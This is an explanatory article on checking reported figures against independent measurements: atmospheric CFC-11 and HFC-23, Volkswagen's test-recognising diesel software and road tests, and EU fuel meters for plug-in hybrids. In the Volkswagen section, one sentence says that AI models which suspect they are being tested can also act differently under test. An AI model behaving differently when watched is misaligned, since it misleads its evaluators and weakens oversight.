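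The timing suggests that enforcement worked, but there was no comparison group like the one in the Gujarat audit experiment. Inspectors found only a small fraction of the production implied by the air samples. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent (±30) of the global decline, so producers elsewhere may have stopped too, perhaps because they feared the publicity.

Emissions also understate how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. Montzka and colleagues estimate unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much gas escapes during foam-making, which air samples can't determine. Air samples are therefore a much stronger check on emissions than on production, which is what countries report.

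### The missing HFC-23

Scientists have found an even larger gap, relative to reported emissions, for HFC-23. This gas is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material. It does little harm to ozone, but a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol and required countries to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 plants "to the extent practicable", starting in 2020 or on ratification, whichever came later.

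HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for about 228 years on average, so nearly all of what is emitted in a year is still in the air at the end of it. In 2023 its concentration averaged 36.8 parts per trillion, 0.97 more than the year before. One part per trillion equals about 12,400 tonnes, so the amount in the air grew by about 12,000 tonnes while another 2,000 broke down (36.8 × 12,400/228). Emissions were therefore about 14,000 tonnes. A 20 percent error in the lifetime would change this total by no more than about 500 tonnes.

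The treaty's scientific advisers reach almost the same total, 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, calculate that 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of that total don't appear in national reports.

Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed well from 1995 to 2014, differing by an average of 700 tonnes a year. A few developing countries then began to report destroying far more of the gas, which should have cut emissions sharply. Measured emissions instead rose to a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*.

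The simplest explanation is that plants destroyed less than they reported. Countries reported generating about 24,000 tonnes in 2023 and destroying or reusing 23,000. If overstated destruction accounts for the whole gap between reported and measured emissions, the amount actually destroyed or reused was about 11,000 tonnes. The plants must be destroying some of the gas, since measured emissions are only about half of what they would be if plants released it all.

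Plants might also generate more HFC-23 than they report. They can produce from 1 to 4 tonnes of it per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and the reported figures work out to about 2. If the real rate were 3, plants would have generated about 35,000 tonnes, and 12,000 would be left even if they had destroyed everything they reported destroying. But it's hard to see why the rate would have jumped around 2015.

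Other sources seem too small to explain the gap between measured and reported emissions. A technical panel attributed 600 to 2,700 tonnes a year to other industrial processes, and chemical reactions in the air add at most about 220 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues say that air samples can't distinguish inaccurate reports from an unknown source. But the gap opened just as reported destruction surged, so overstated destruction probably explains much of it.

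### Emissions without an address

Measurements at Gosan indicate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, give or take 700, while China reported 900 for the entire country. An earlier, less precise estimate from a Chinese institute's station in Guangzhou is consistent with this. Some rich countries also under-report. North-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes a year but reported roughly 20. Australia emitted less than half of what it reported.

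The regional estimates of HFC-23 emissions add up to only 6,100 tonnes, or 43 percent of the global total. Scientists have no recent estimates for five countries that make HCFC-22: Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States. These countries reported generating about 7 percent of the world's HFC-23, or 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. That gas must come from parts of China and other countries that the stations don't cover, from unreported by-product, or from other sources.

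### Separate networks and a treaty that could act

Besides NOAA's network, an international group of scientists runs the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). Both networks detected the fall in CFC-11 after 2018. Comparing them also helps to catch errors that either could miss alone. From 2008 to 2012, some NOAA instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 parts per trillion a year faster than AGAGE's did, a difference equivalent to almost 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration in 2016. A satellite instrument provides a similar check on AGAGE's HFC-23 measurements. It recorded an average rise of 1.03 parts per trillion a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with AGAGE's 1.07.

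The Montreal Protocol's member countries meet every year and can press one another to act on these measurements. The treaty plainly forbade new production of CFC-11, and CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls that production the treaty's first known substantive violation. HFC-23 is a harder case because plants may lawfully generate it and the treaty's phrase "to the extent practicable" leaves room for argument. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members discussed the continuing gap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

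### Station coverage and funding

After the CFC-11 affair, countries began working to extend measurements to more regions, AGAGE scientist Ray Weiss told the University of Bristol (2021). Five years later, the Kigali meeting discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly the global South, but reached no decision. Delegates talked about financing, data-sharing and liability, but could not agree on matters such as how stations would operate in host countries.

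Money for monitoring is also limited. The meeting agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but that fund is mainly for helping developing countries phase out HCFCs and reduce HFCs, not for monitoring the air. A separate trust fund supports observations, and its advisory committee weighs proposals against the money available, according to *Expanding the Watch*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Stations that track the ozone layer itself are also under pressure. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to follow the layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, as reported by Arete News in *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

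A station's location affects its independence as well as its coverage. China had no control over the stations that traced its CFC-11, because they were in South Korea and Japan. A new station inside a country with HCFC-22 plants would measure that country's emissions more precisely, but it would need the government's permission to operate and perhaps to publish the data.

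## Diesel cars: exhaust on the road against certified limits

Unlike China's foam makers, who could not reach the air samplers in South Korea and Japan, a carmaker can influence the test of its exhaust, because it builds the car and chooses the software that runs the engine. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks. University researchers found the excess by driving a few cars around California with instruments on board.

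### The laboratory test

A regulator has to certify a new model before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval in Europe. In the United States, the manufacturer tests the car and sends the results to the EPA with its application, so the certified emissions are self-reported.

For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American pattern, FTP-75, imitates a city trip of 17.8 kilometres with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and never exceeds 91 kilometres an hour. The laboratory is kept between 20 and 30°C. Regulators publish these conditions so that anyone can repeat the test and every car is tested in the same way. But publication also lets manufacturers change how a car behaves under exactly those conditions,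 as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017).

Diesel makers had good reason to scale back emission controls on the road, because every way of cutting nitrogen oxides has a drawback. Feeding exhaust back into the engine produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. A storage trap in the exhaust fills up within minutes, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear it. Injecting a urea solution into the exhaust works better, but the car has to carry the fluid and someone has to refill the tank.

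Regulators also checked cars after they went on sale, but mostly on the same rollers with the same speed patterns. The EPA's own spot checks covered only a few dozen vehicles a year and did not catch Volkswagen.

### Measuring exhaust in a moving car

A portable emissions measurement system does the laboratory's job on the road. Engineers fit a tube with a flow meter over the exhaust pipe, and a heated line carries a sample of the gas to analysers inside the car. To measure nitrogen oxides, the analyser converts them to nitric oxide and mixes it with ozone, which produces a faint glow. The brighter the glow, the more nitric oxide there is. A satellite navigation receiver records the car's speed and position. The calculation is

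emissions per kilometre = (concentration × exhaust flow, added up over the trip) / distance

A car that emits 0.01 grams of nitrogen oxides a second while travelling at 20 metres a second emits 0.5 grams per kilometre. That is almost 12 times the American limit for the cars in the California study, which was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The emissions calculation doesn't use the certified figure, so its result doesn't depend on what the manufacturer reported.

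The equipment is bulky. In the California study, the instruments, gas bottles and two people added just over 300 kilograms to each of the smaller cars, about as much as four adult passengers. The team powered the instruments with a petrol generator, because drawing electricity from the car would have made its engine work harder.

The researchers also ran the portable system on one of the cars in a California government laboratory, alongside the laboratory's own instruments. The portable system's nitrogen oxide readings were 19 percent lower on the American city cycle and 5 percent lower on the European cycle, errors too small to make a clean car appear to emit 15 times the limit.

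### The West Virginia study

Road tests in Europe had found diesel cars emitting on average four to seven times the European limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, wanted to know how much diesels emitted in the United States, where the limits were stricter. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

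Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, two from rental agencies and one from a private owner, for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove the cars on a Los Angeles motorway, through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up a mountain road to Mt. Baldy, though not every car covered every route. They called the cars A, B and C in the report, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with high emissions as Volkswagens.

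| Car | Control of nitrogen oxides | On the road | City cycle on rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Storage trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 0.4 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Around or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Some of the excess could have had innocent causes, such as hills and extra weight, which make an engine work harder. Diesel cars also have to burn the soot out of their filters every few hundred kilometres, which raised car A's emissions by 38 percent on the San Diego route. But no such effect comes close to a factor of 15. Starting conditions should also have made emissions lower on the road, because every road trip began with a warm engine, while the city cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually highest.

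Hard driving didn't explain the results either. Car B emitted 97 percent less than the limit on the rollers, even in a faster, more aggressive test cycle. The researchers then drove the same car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways, and it averaged six times the limit. It stayed below the limit on some flat stretches with cruise control on.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its controls might be limiting urea use so that owners could refill less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their caution was sensible, because road measurements could show that the cars' emissions were high but not why.

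Horiba, which made the main portable instrument, had first approached the university about the project. The company stood to gain if regulators took up road testing. The comparison with the government laboratory and the regulators' later findings reduce the concern that this interest biased the results.

### Volkswagen's admission

The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's clean-air regulator, pressed Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and in December 2014 recalled cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars and found only a limited improvement. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

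Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015). Regulators announced the violation on 18 September and said it involved roughly 482,000 cars in the United States (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of its engine had a second set of control settings meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

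A week after the announcement, CARB warned all carmakers that it would start testing with unfamiliar driving cycles as well as the standard ones. By early November it had used them to find the same behaviour in two larger Volkswagen group cars with 3.0-litre engines. This method supplements road testing. The car stays on the rollers, where engineers can control the temperature and load, but it no longer follows the pattern its software is designed to recognise. If emissions jump after a change that should hardly affect the engine, a likely explanation is that the software recognises the standard test.

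Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company had put the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues worked out how the defeat device operated by studying engine software and technical documents, many of which they got from car-tuning enthusiasts. They also searched 926 versions of the software with an automated tool and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them.

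If the temperatures and air pressure at start-up were within certain ranges, Volkswagen's software treated the car as possibly being tested and ran the engine cleanly. It then checked for signs that the car was on an ordinary trip. This default helped conceal the cheating, because running dirty in the laboratory could expose it, while running cleanly on the road by mistake would only reduce performance slightly.

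The best evidence that a car was being tested was the distance it had covered in a given time, which is predictable when a car follows a fixed speed pattern. In ten minutes, a car covers about 6 kilometres at the city cycle's average speed but would cover 13 on the Los Angeles motorway route. The software stored upper and lower bounds on distance for several official cycles and switched to the dirtier settings once the car was outside all of them. Later versions stored ten sets of bounds and, for some of these, also checked the steering wheel, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering.

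Contag and colleagues found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X that used a timer. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs relied instead on whether the air conditioning was on, since testers at the time always left it off. When it was on, the cars ran on a richer fuel mixture that stopped the engine stalling but put carbon monoxide over the limit.

Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test and lowered the car's emissions while it ran, so the company didn't have to tamper with the regulators' instruments or data. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they didn't reflect emissions on the road, and repeating the same test would have given the same result. This problem can arise with any test that the subject can recognise, including tests of AI models that suspect they are being tested.

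### The warning from truck engines

Volkswagen's engineers were designing the software by 2006, according to the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement with the Justice Department. They had concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the new American limit and attracted enough buyers. Some objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The first cars with the software were 2009 models and had been on sale for about seven years when the company confessed.

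American regulators had dealt with a similar fraud less than a decade before the design work began. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines that held 95 percent of the American market settled charges that they had sold 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. The engines met the limits in the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much on the motorway. The settlement cost the companies over a billion dollars, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Carmakers had also settled defeat-device cases, General Motors in 1995 for half a million Cadillacs, and Ford and Honda in 1998.

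The truck settlement led to emissions standards for heavy engines in actual use, according to Kappanna's *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (2015). As part of the settlement, a West Virginia team also pioneered portable testing. One of its members, Daniel Carder, later helped to lead the 2014 study, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015). But in 2014 the United States still did not require road tests for passenger cars. Regulators continued to certify cars on rollers, even though they had evidence that manufacturers would cheat a known test and had a tool for catching them.

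The threat of fines didn't deter Volkswagen either. The civil penalty in 1998 came to about $64 per engine, and even the full billion dollars, much of which was spent on cleaner engines, came to less than $800 per engine. A company that expected to escape detection for years might well have taken that risk.

### Engine protection as a defence

A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without containing an illegal device. A manufacturer might choose a catalyst that is large enough for the gentle accelerations of the test but too small for a steep hill. Tuning a car to the test in this way can be legal. American law defines a defeat device as one that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, such as when the car needs the device to protect it against damage or accident. European law has a very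 similar definition.

The exception for protecting the engine became the industry's main defence in Europe. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides, emitting on average more than six times as much as allowed, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers acknowledged that their software reduced emission controls in some conditions, but argued that the law allowed it.

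Many diesel cars had a thermal window, a range of outside temperatures in which the engine recirculates its exhaust fully. Outside this range, the software reduces recirculation, which manufacturers say prevents deposits from clogging the engine. Unlike Volkswagen's original device, a thermal window works the same way on the road as in the laboratory at the same temperature. But the European laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, and much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year.

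The EU's Court of Justice has read the exception narrowly. In 2020 it ruled that preventing gradual wear or clogging was not enough, and that the device had to prevent sudden damage that would make driving dangerous. In 2022 the court considered a temperature window of 15 to 33°C and added that a device could not qualify if it had to operate for most of the year. In August 2025 it ruled that a carmaker could not escape liability merely because a national authority had approved the car. American truck-engine makers had tried a similar argument in 1998, insisting that the EPA knew about their designs, according to *'EPA Betrayed Us'* in Transport Topics.

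Carmakers did much better in Britain, where the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan in July 2026, though it found some faults. The trial examined 20 sample cars, and the ruling also binds about 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers (Digi.no, *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*). The High Court refused permission to appeal in October (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), and the claimants' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). In November Mercedes argued that buyers of cars with defeat devices had suffered no loss and that it owed them nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

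The carmakers' victory doesn't mean that their cars were clean on the road. The judge had to decide whether the control systems were illegal, and a car could exceed the limit in traffic at a time when regulators enforced it only in the laboratory. Testers can measure a car's emissions on the road at fairly low cost, but deciding whether the excess was unlawful took a High Court trial that began in October 2025 and produced its main ruling nine months later.

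### Road tests in type approval

The European Commission was working on a better test before the scandal. By 2014 a working group had narrowed its options to road tests with portable instruments and laboratory tests with randomly generated speed patterns. Members of the group supplied most of the data for a study by the ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. The EU chose the road test and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test on rollers.

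The rules let a car emit more on the road than in the laboratory, where the limit for diesels is 0.08 grams per kilometre. The EU has reduced the allowance in steps:

| New models from | Allowed multiple of the limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road (grams per km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 0.168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 0.114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 0.088 |

The official reason for a permanent margin is that portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory. That could justify the latest margin but hardly the original 110 percent. The West Virginia team's portable instrument already gave readings within 5 to 19 percent of the laboratory's in 2013, so most of the original margin was a concession to give manufacturers time.

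A test trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and divides its distance roughly equally between town, country and motorway. The original rules required a temperature between −7 and 35°C and an altitude of no more than 1,300 metres, and they limited how hard the driver could accelerate. For the coldest, hottest and highest parts of those ranges, testers divide the measured emissions by 1.6. A stretch driven at −5°C with emissions of 0.18 grams per kilometre therefore counts as 0.1125, just under the 2020 allowance.

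Roadside measurements in European cities show that diesels that had to pass the road test emit far lower levels of nitrogen oxides than earlier cars certified to the same laboratory limit. New catalysts and stricter courts may have contributed, but road testing gave manufacturers a strong reason to fit equipment that works outside the laboratory.

### Tuning a car to the road test

Manufacturers can still tune a car to a road test with published boundaries. In the California study, Car C's emissions were around or below the limit on its other routes but about ten times the limit on the road to Mt. Baldy, which climbs from 300 to 1,320 metres on a 59-kilometre trip. That route would have been invalid under the original European rules because it goes slightly above the altitude limit and climbs over 1,700 metres per 100 kilometres, more than the permitted 1,200. A car like C could therefore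 have passed the European test without any reduction in its emissions in the mountains.

A carmaker could also deliberately relax the emission controls just outside the road test's boundaries, such as below −7°C. Passing the test doesn't exempt a car from the rules on defeat devices, so the legality would depend on those rules.

A road test is harder for a car's software to detect than a laboratory cycle, because the route and traffic vary and the driver has to steer. Detection may still be possible. The test equipment adds weight and changes the exhaust pipe, and testers may plug a data logger into the car's diagnostic port, as the West Virginia team did. Software could in principle respond to any of these clues.

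Tuning to the road test does much less harm than tuning to the old laboratory test. The road test's boundaries cover most ordinary European driving, so a car that is clean everywhere inside them is clean on most trips. A car can still emit more outside them. Regulators can reduce this risk by sometimes testing outside the published conditions, as CARB did on the rollers, and by testing cars they have bought or rented themselves.

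### Roadside remote sensing

Roadside sensors can measure a car's exhaust without any equipment on board. The instrument shines a beam of light across the lane and measures the gases by the light they absorb. The plume thins quickly, so analysts use the ratio of nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide, which changes little as the plume disperses. A camera photographs the number plate, and a vehicle register supplies the model and its certified emission standard.

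This is the hardest of these tests for a carmaker to cheat, because the owner is driving the car on an ordinary trip and nothing about it changes before it reaches the beam. The ICCT (2020) lists finding unidentified defeat devices and measuring how much tampering occurs among the reasons for collecting such real-world data. Owners sometimes remove emission controls, which no test of a new car can detect.

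A single reading takes less than a second and is weak evidence of a car's usual emissions, because the car might be accelerating hard or cleaning its soot filter at that moment. As with methane leaks, averaging many readings reduces random error but not a bias they all share, such as one caused by always placing the sensor on an uphill slip road. Analysts therefore have to compare cars under similar conditions or measure at many sites.

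Roadside sensing can also depend on the manufacturer's figures. The light beam independently measures the ratio of the exhaust gases, which gives the nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel. The legal limit is per kilometre, so analysts also need to know how much fuel the car burns per kilometre, and official figures understate how much cars use on the road. Suppose a diesel emits 5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel and burns 50 grams of fuel per kilometre, but its official figure is 40. An analyst who uses the official figure will calculate 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, a fifth less than the actual 0.25.

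## Fuel consumption: on-board meters against certified values

The European Union uses certified fuel figures to decide whether carmakers meet its climate targets, so it matters that these figures are too low. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they burn on the road. Readings from almost 8 million cars show that conventional models emit nearly a fifth more carbon dioxide than their certified values. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emit about five times their certified values.

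Carmakers build these meters and supplied all the readings published by mid-2026, so they could have influenced the results. The results are still believable, mainly because they are so unflattering to the carmakers.

### What depends on the certified value

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.28 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so anyone who knows a car's fuel consumption can calculate its emissions. A car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 137 grams per kilometre.

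Each carmaker has to keep the average emissions of its new cars below a limit. The pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl gives the limit for 2025 to 2029 as 93.6 grams per kilometre, adjusted a little for each company (*Good on Paper*, 2026). A company that exceeds its limit pays €95 per excess gram for every new car it registered that year. If it registered a million cars and was 5 grams over, it would owe €475 million. Regulators calculate the average from certified values, which come from the laboratory test, and count battery-electric cars as zero.

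A gap between certified and real emissions can arise without cheating, because people drive faster than the test cycle, carry luggage and turn on the air conditioning. But if the test were merely too gentle, the gap should stay about the same from year to year. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026), a study for the ICCT, that under the old European test the gap grew from 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 to around 37 percent for those registered in 2016. Driving habits can hardly have changed that much, so carmakers were probably getting better at the test. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30 percent under the old test and about 8 percent under the new one.

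### Drivers' logs and fuel cards

Before on-board meters, researchers estimated the gap from records that drivers kept. On the German website Spritmonitor.de, drivers enter the litres they buy and the kilometres they cover, and dividing total litres by total kilometres gives the car's real consumption. Díaz and colleagues used such logs for about 302,000 cars. Fuel cards, which many employers give to drivers of company cars, produce similar records. The card logs the litres at the pump, and the driver usually enters the mileage.

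Carmakers can't influence drivers' fuel logs, and the logs don't depend on the certified figures. But the drivers aren't a random sample. People who log every tank may drive more economically than most. The cars on Spritmonitor are also mostly privately owned, and the gap between actual and certified consumption has tended to be about 8 percentage points larger for company cars.

An earlier ICCT study with the same title, from 2024, used the logs to estimate a gap of 14 percent for cars registered in 2022. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that the data were "not fully representative" and that the on-board meters were the EU's only official source, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The ICCT later found a larger gap using data from the meters.

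### How the readings reach the regulator

The meter is mostly software. The engine's control computer tracks how much fuel the engine uses, and the meter stores the lifetime total along with the distance driven. In plug-in hybrids, the meter also records electricity use and splits the totals by driving mode.

Dealers read the meters during repairs and maintenance, and some cars send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, according to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*. Manufacturers pass these data to the European Commission the following year. Since 2023 inspectors have also collected readings at periodic roadworthiness tests, if the owner consents, and national governments submit those readings. But by June 2026 the agency had published only the manufacturers' data.

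The manufacturers' role is growing under the EU's Euro 7 rules, which require new models approved from 29 November 2026 to send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly. Regulators should get more data sooner, but all of it will pass through the manufacturers' own computers.

### Readings from 8 million cars

Díaz and colleagues narrowed 12.5 million records to 7.8 million cars, mainly by removing incomplete records and repeat readings. In the table, "conventional" covers petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that can't be plugged in. A gap of 401 percent means the cars emitted five times their certified value.

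| Year of registration | Gap, conventional cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of new plug-ins in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% | 16% |

The gap between metered and certified fuel consumption for conventional cars ranged from about 9 percent for Toyotas to 26 percent for Renaults and Fiats. Among plug-in hybrids, Mercedes had by far the largest gap, at 614 percent for cars registered in 2023. Mercedes also made more than 90 percent of that year's diesel plug-in hybrids, which had an even larger gap than petrol ones.

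Because of these gaps, certified values greatly overstate Europe's progress in cutting new-car emissions. Between 2018 and 2023, average certified emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent, while estimated real emissions fell by 15 percent. Excluding battery-electric cars, the certified average fell by 16 percent and the estimated real average by only 1 percent.

The figures for 2023 are the least certain. Older cars have had more garage visits, so the data cover them better, and newer cars that report wirelessly are more likely to be expensive models. Of the raw records for cars registered in 2023, 44 percent were unusable, for example because key figures were missing or the car had covered less than 500 kilometres. Díaz and colleagues weighted the results by how many cars of each kind were registered. This corrects for the mix of models in the sample, but not for owners' unusual driving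 habits.

### Why other estimates are nearer 300 percent

Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) puts real emissions at three to five times the certified values, based on readings from about a million plug-ins. The middle of that range is four times the certified value, a gap of 300 percent. Much of the difference from the ICCT's 401 percent comes from the choice of registration years. If plug-ins were spread across the three years like all the cars in the ICCT's sample, the average gap for the whole period would be about 306 percent.

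The average gap also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one plug-in hybrid is certified at 20 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and emits 120, while another is certified at 50 and emits 130. Their gaps are 500 and 160 percent, which average 330 percent. Added together, the two cars emit 250 grams against a certified 70, a gap of 257 percent. The ICCT averages the gaps of individual cars because it wants to know how realistic the figures are for a driver. The European Commission's researchers compare totals, which is a better way to estimate the whole fleet's extra emissions.

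The averaging method seems to affect the gap less than the year of registration does. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* compares average emissions and gives a gap of 386 percent for cars registered in 2023, close to the ICCT's figure. For cars registered in 2024, the gap was 500 percent.

Most of that last increase in the gap came from a fall in the certified average without a matching improvement on the road. The certified average fell from 28 to 24 grams per kilometre, while real emissions rose by 5 percent, from 138 to 145. If the certified average had stayed at 28, the gap would have been about 420 percent.

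### The plug-in formula

A plug-in hybrid can run mainly on its battery until the charge is low and then mainly on its engine. The laboratory test measures both modes, but regulators have to assume how owners will divide their driving between them. The assumed share of driving in battery mode is the utility factor, or UF:

certified CO2 = UF × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − UF) × CO2 in engine mode

If a car emits 10 grams per kilometre in battery mode and 150 in engine mode, a utility factor of 0.8 gives it a certified value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 150, or 38 grams per kilometre. If its owner drives only 30 percent of the distance in battery mode, it emits an average of 108.

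Too high a utility factor isn't the whole problem, because battery mode permits engine use. The term means that the car is drawing down its battery, and the engine may still switch on to help. Like other cars, plug-ins also burn more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. The last row of this table uses invented but plausible numbers for both effects:

| Case | Battery mode (g/km) | Engine mode (g/km) | Share in battery mode | Result (g/km) | Gap |
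|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10 | 150 | 0.8 | 38 | – |
| Less driving in battery mode | 10 | 150 | 0.3 | 108 | 184% |
| Higher emissions in both modes as well | 50 | 180 | 0.3 | 141 | 271% |

The choice of utility factor can decide whether a company meets its target. Suppose it sells two of these plug-ins for every three petrol cars certified at 130 grams. If the plug-ins are counted at 38 grams, its average is 93.2, just under the limit of 93.6. If they are counted at 108 grams, its average is 121.2, and it would be fined about €2,600 for every car sold.

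The regulation sets the utility factor from a curve that rises with a car's electric range. A bigger battery therefore lowers the certified value even if the owner never plugs the car in. This probably helps explain why certified emissions fell in 2024, when the average range of new plug-ins grew by about 10 kilometres, to 78. T&E's figures for that year show no sign that the longer range reduced emissions on the road, though they cover only 220,000 cars, whose drivers may not be typical.

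### Drivers who don't charge

Carmakers reply that they can't make their customers plug in. The presidents of the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations made this case to the Commission in a March 2026 letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (Källenius and Zink, 2026). They wrote that the electric share of driving ranges from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia. It is highest where public chargers are common and electricity is affordable. They concluded that governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology.

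They have a point about who is responsible, but a certified value is supposed to describe emissions, whoever is to blame for them. Even at 50 percent, the car in the example would emit 80 grams, more than twice its certified 38. Carmakers also have some influence on charging, since they decide how large the battery is, how fast it charges and how readily the engine switches on.

The associations also have a commercial concern. EU rules treat cars certified at under 50 grams as low-emission vehicles, which can qualify them for incentives. The car in the example needs a utility factor of more than 0.71 to fall below that limit. The letter warns that further corrections would push most plug-ins above the limit.

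### The 2025 correction and the frozen one

The EU lowered the assumed utility factors in 2025 and planned to lower them again, in what is usually called the 2027 correction, starting with newly approved models on 29 November 2026. One day before that date, the Commission proposed postponing the correction until 2030 for plug-ins with at least 80 kilometres of electric range. It said the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-ins and reward longer ranges (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The German carmakers' association welcomed the proposal.

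The freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November, but member states and the European Parliament can still object (Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026)). A committee of national representatives is due to vote on 8 December, according to LeRaffl. The Commission intends to update the utility factor regularly from 2030, using data on how people actually drive.

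Nobody yet knows how much the 2025 correction has helped, because the newest published readings come from cars registered in 2024. The ICCT's Peter Mock told newmobility.news (2026) that certified values would remain inaccurate even with the correction. The Öko-Institut expects the planned corrections to narrow the gap significantly but not close it. The institute estimates that suspending them could add as much as 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in Germany alone.

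The 80-kilometre condition is a weak incentive, since the average plug-in sold in 2024 was already within 2 kilometres of it. The Commission's stated reasons concern investment and don't show that the frozen utility factors are accurate. If the EU wants to help carmakers, it can loosen the targets openly. The Parliament's environment committee voted in November 2026 to do that for 2035, replacing a 100 percent cut in new-car emissions with an 87.5 percent cut (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Loosening the targets harms the climate, but it doesn't require anyone to certify emissions figures that the EU's own data contradict.

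### Could a carmaker falsify the meter?

The certified values have almost no influence on the meter data. Díaz and colleagues discarded conventional cars that emitted more than three times their certified value or over 30 grams less than it, but implausible readings of all kinds made up only 0.2 percent of the records. Tampering is a bigger concern, because the carmaker writes the software and handles the data.

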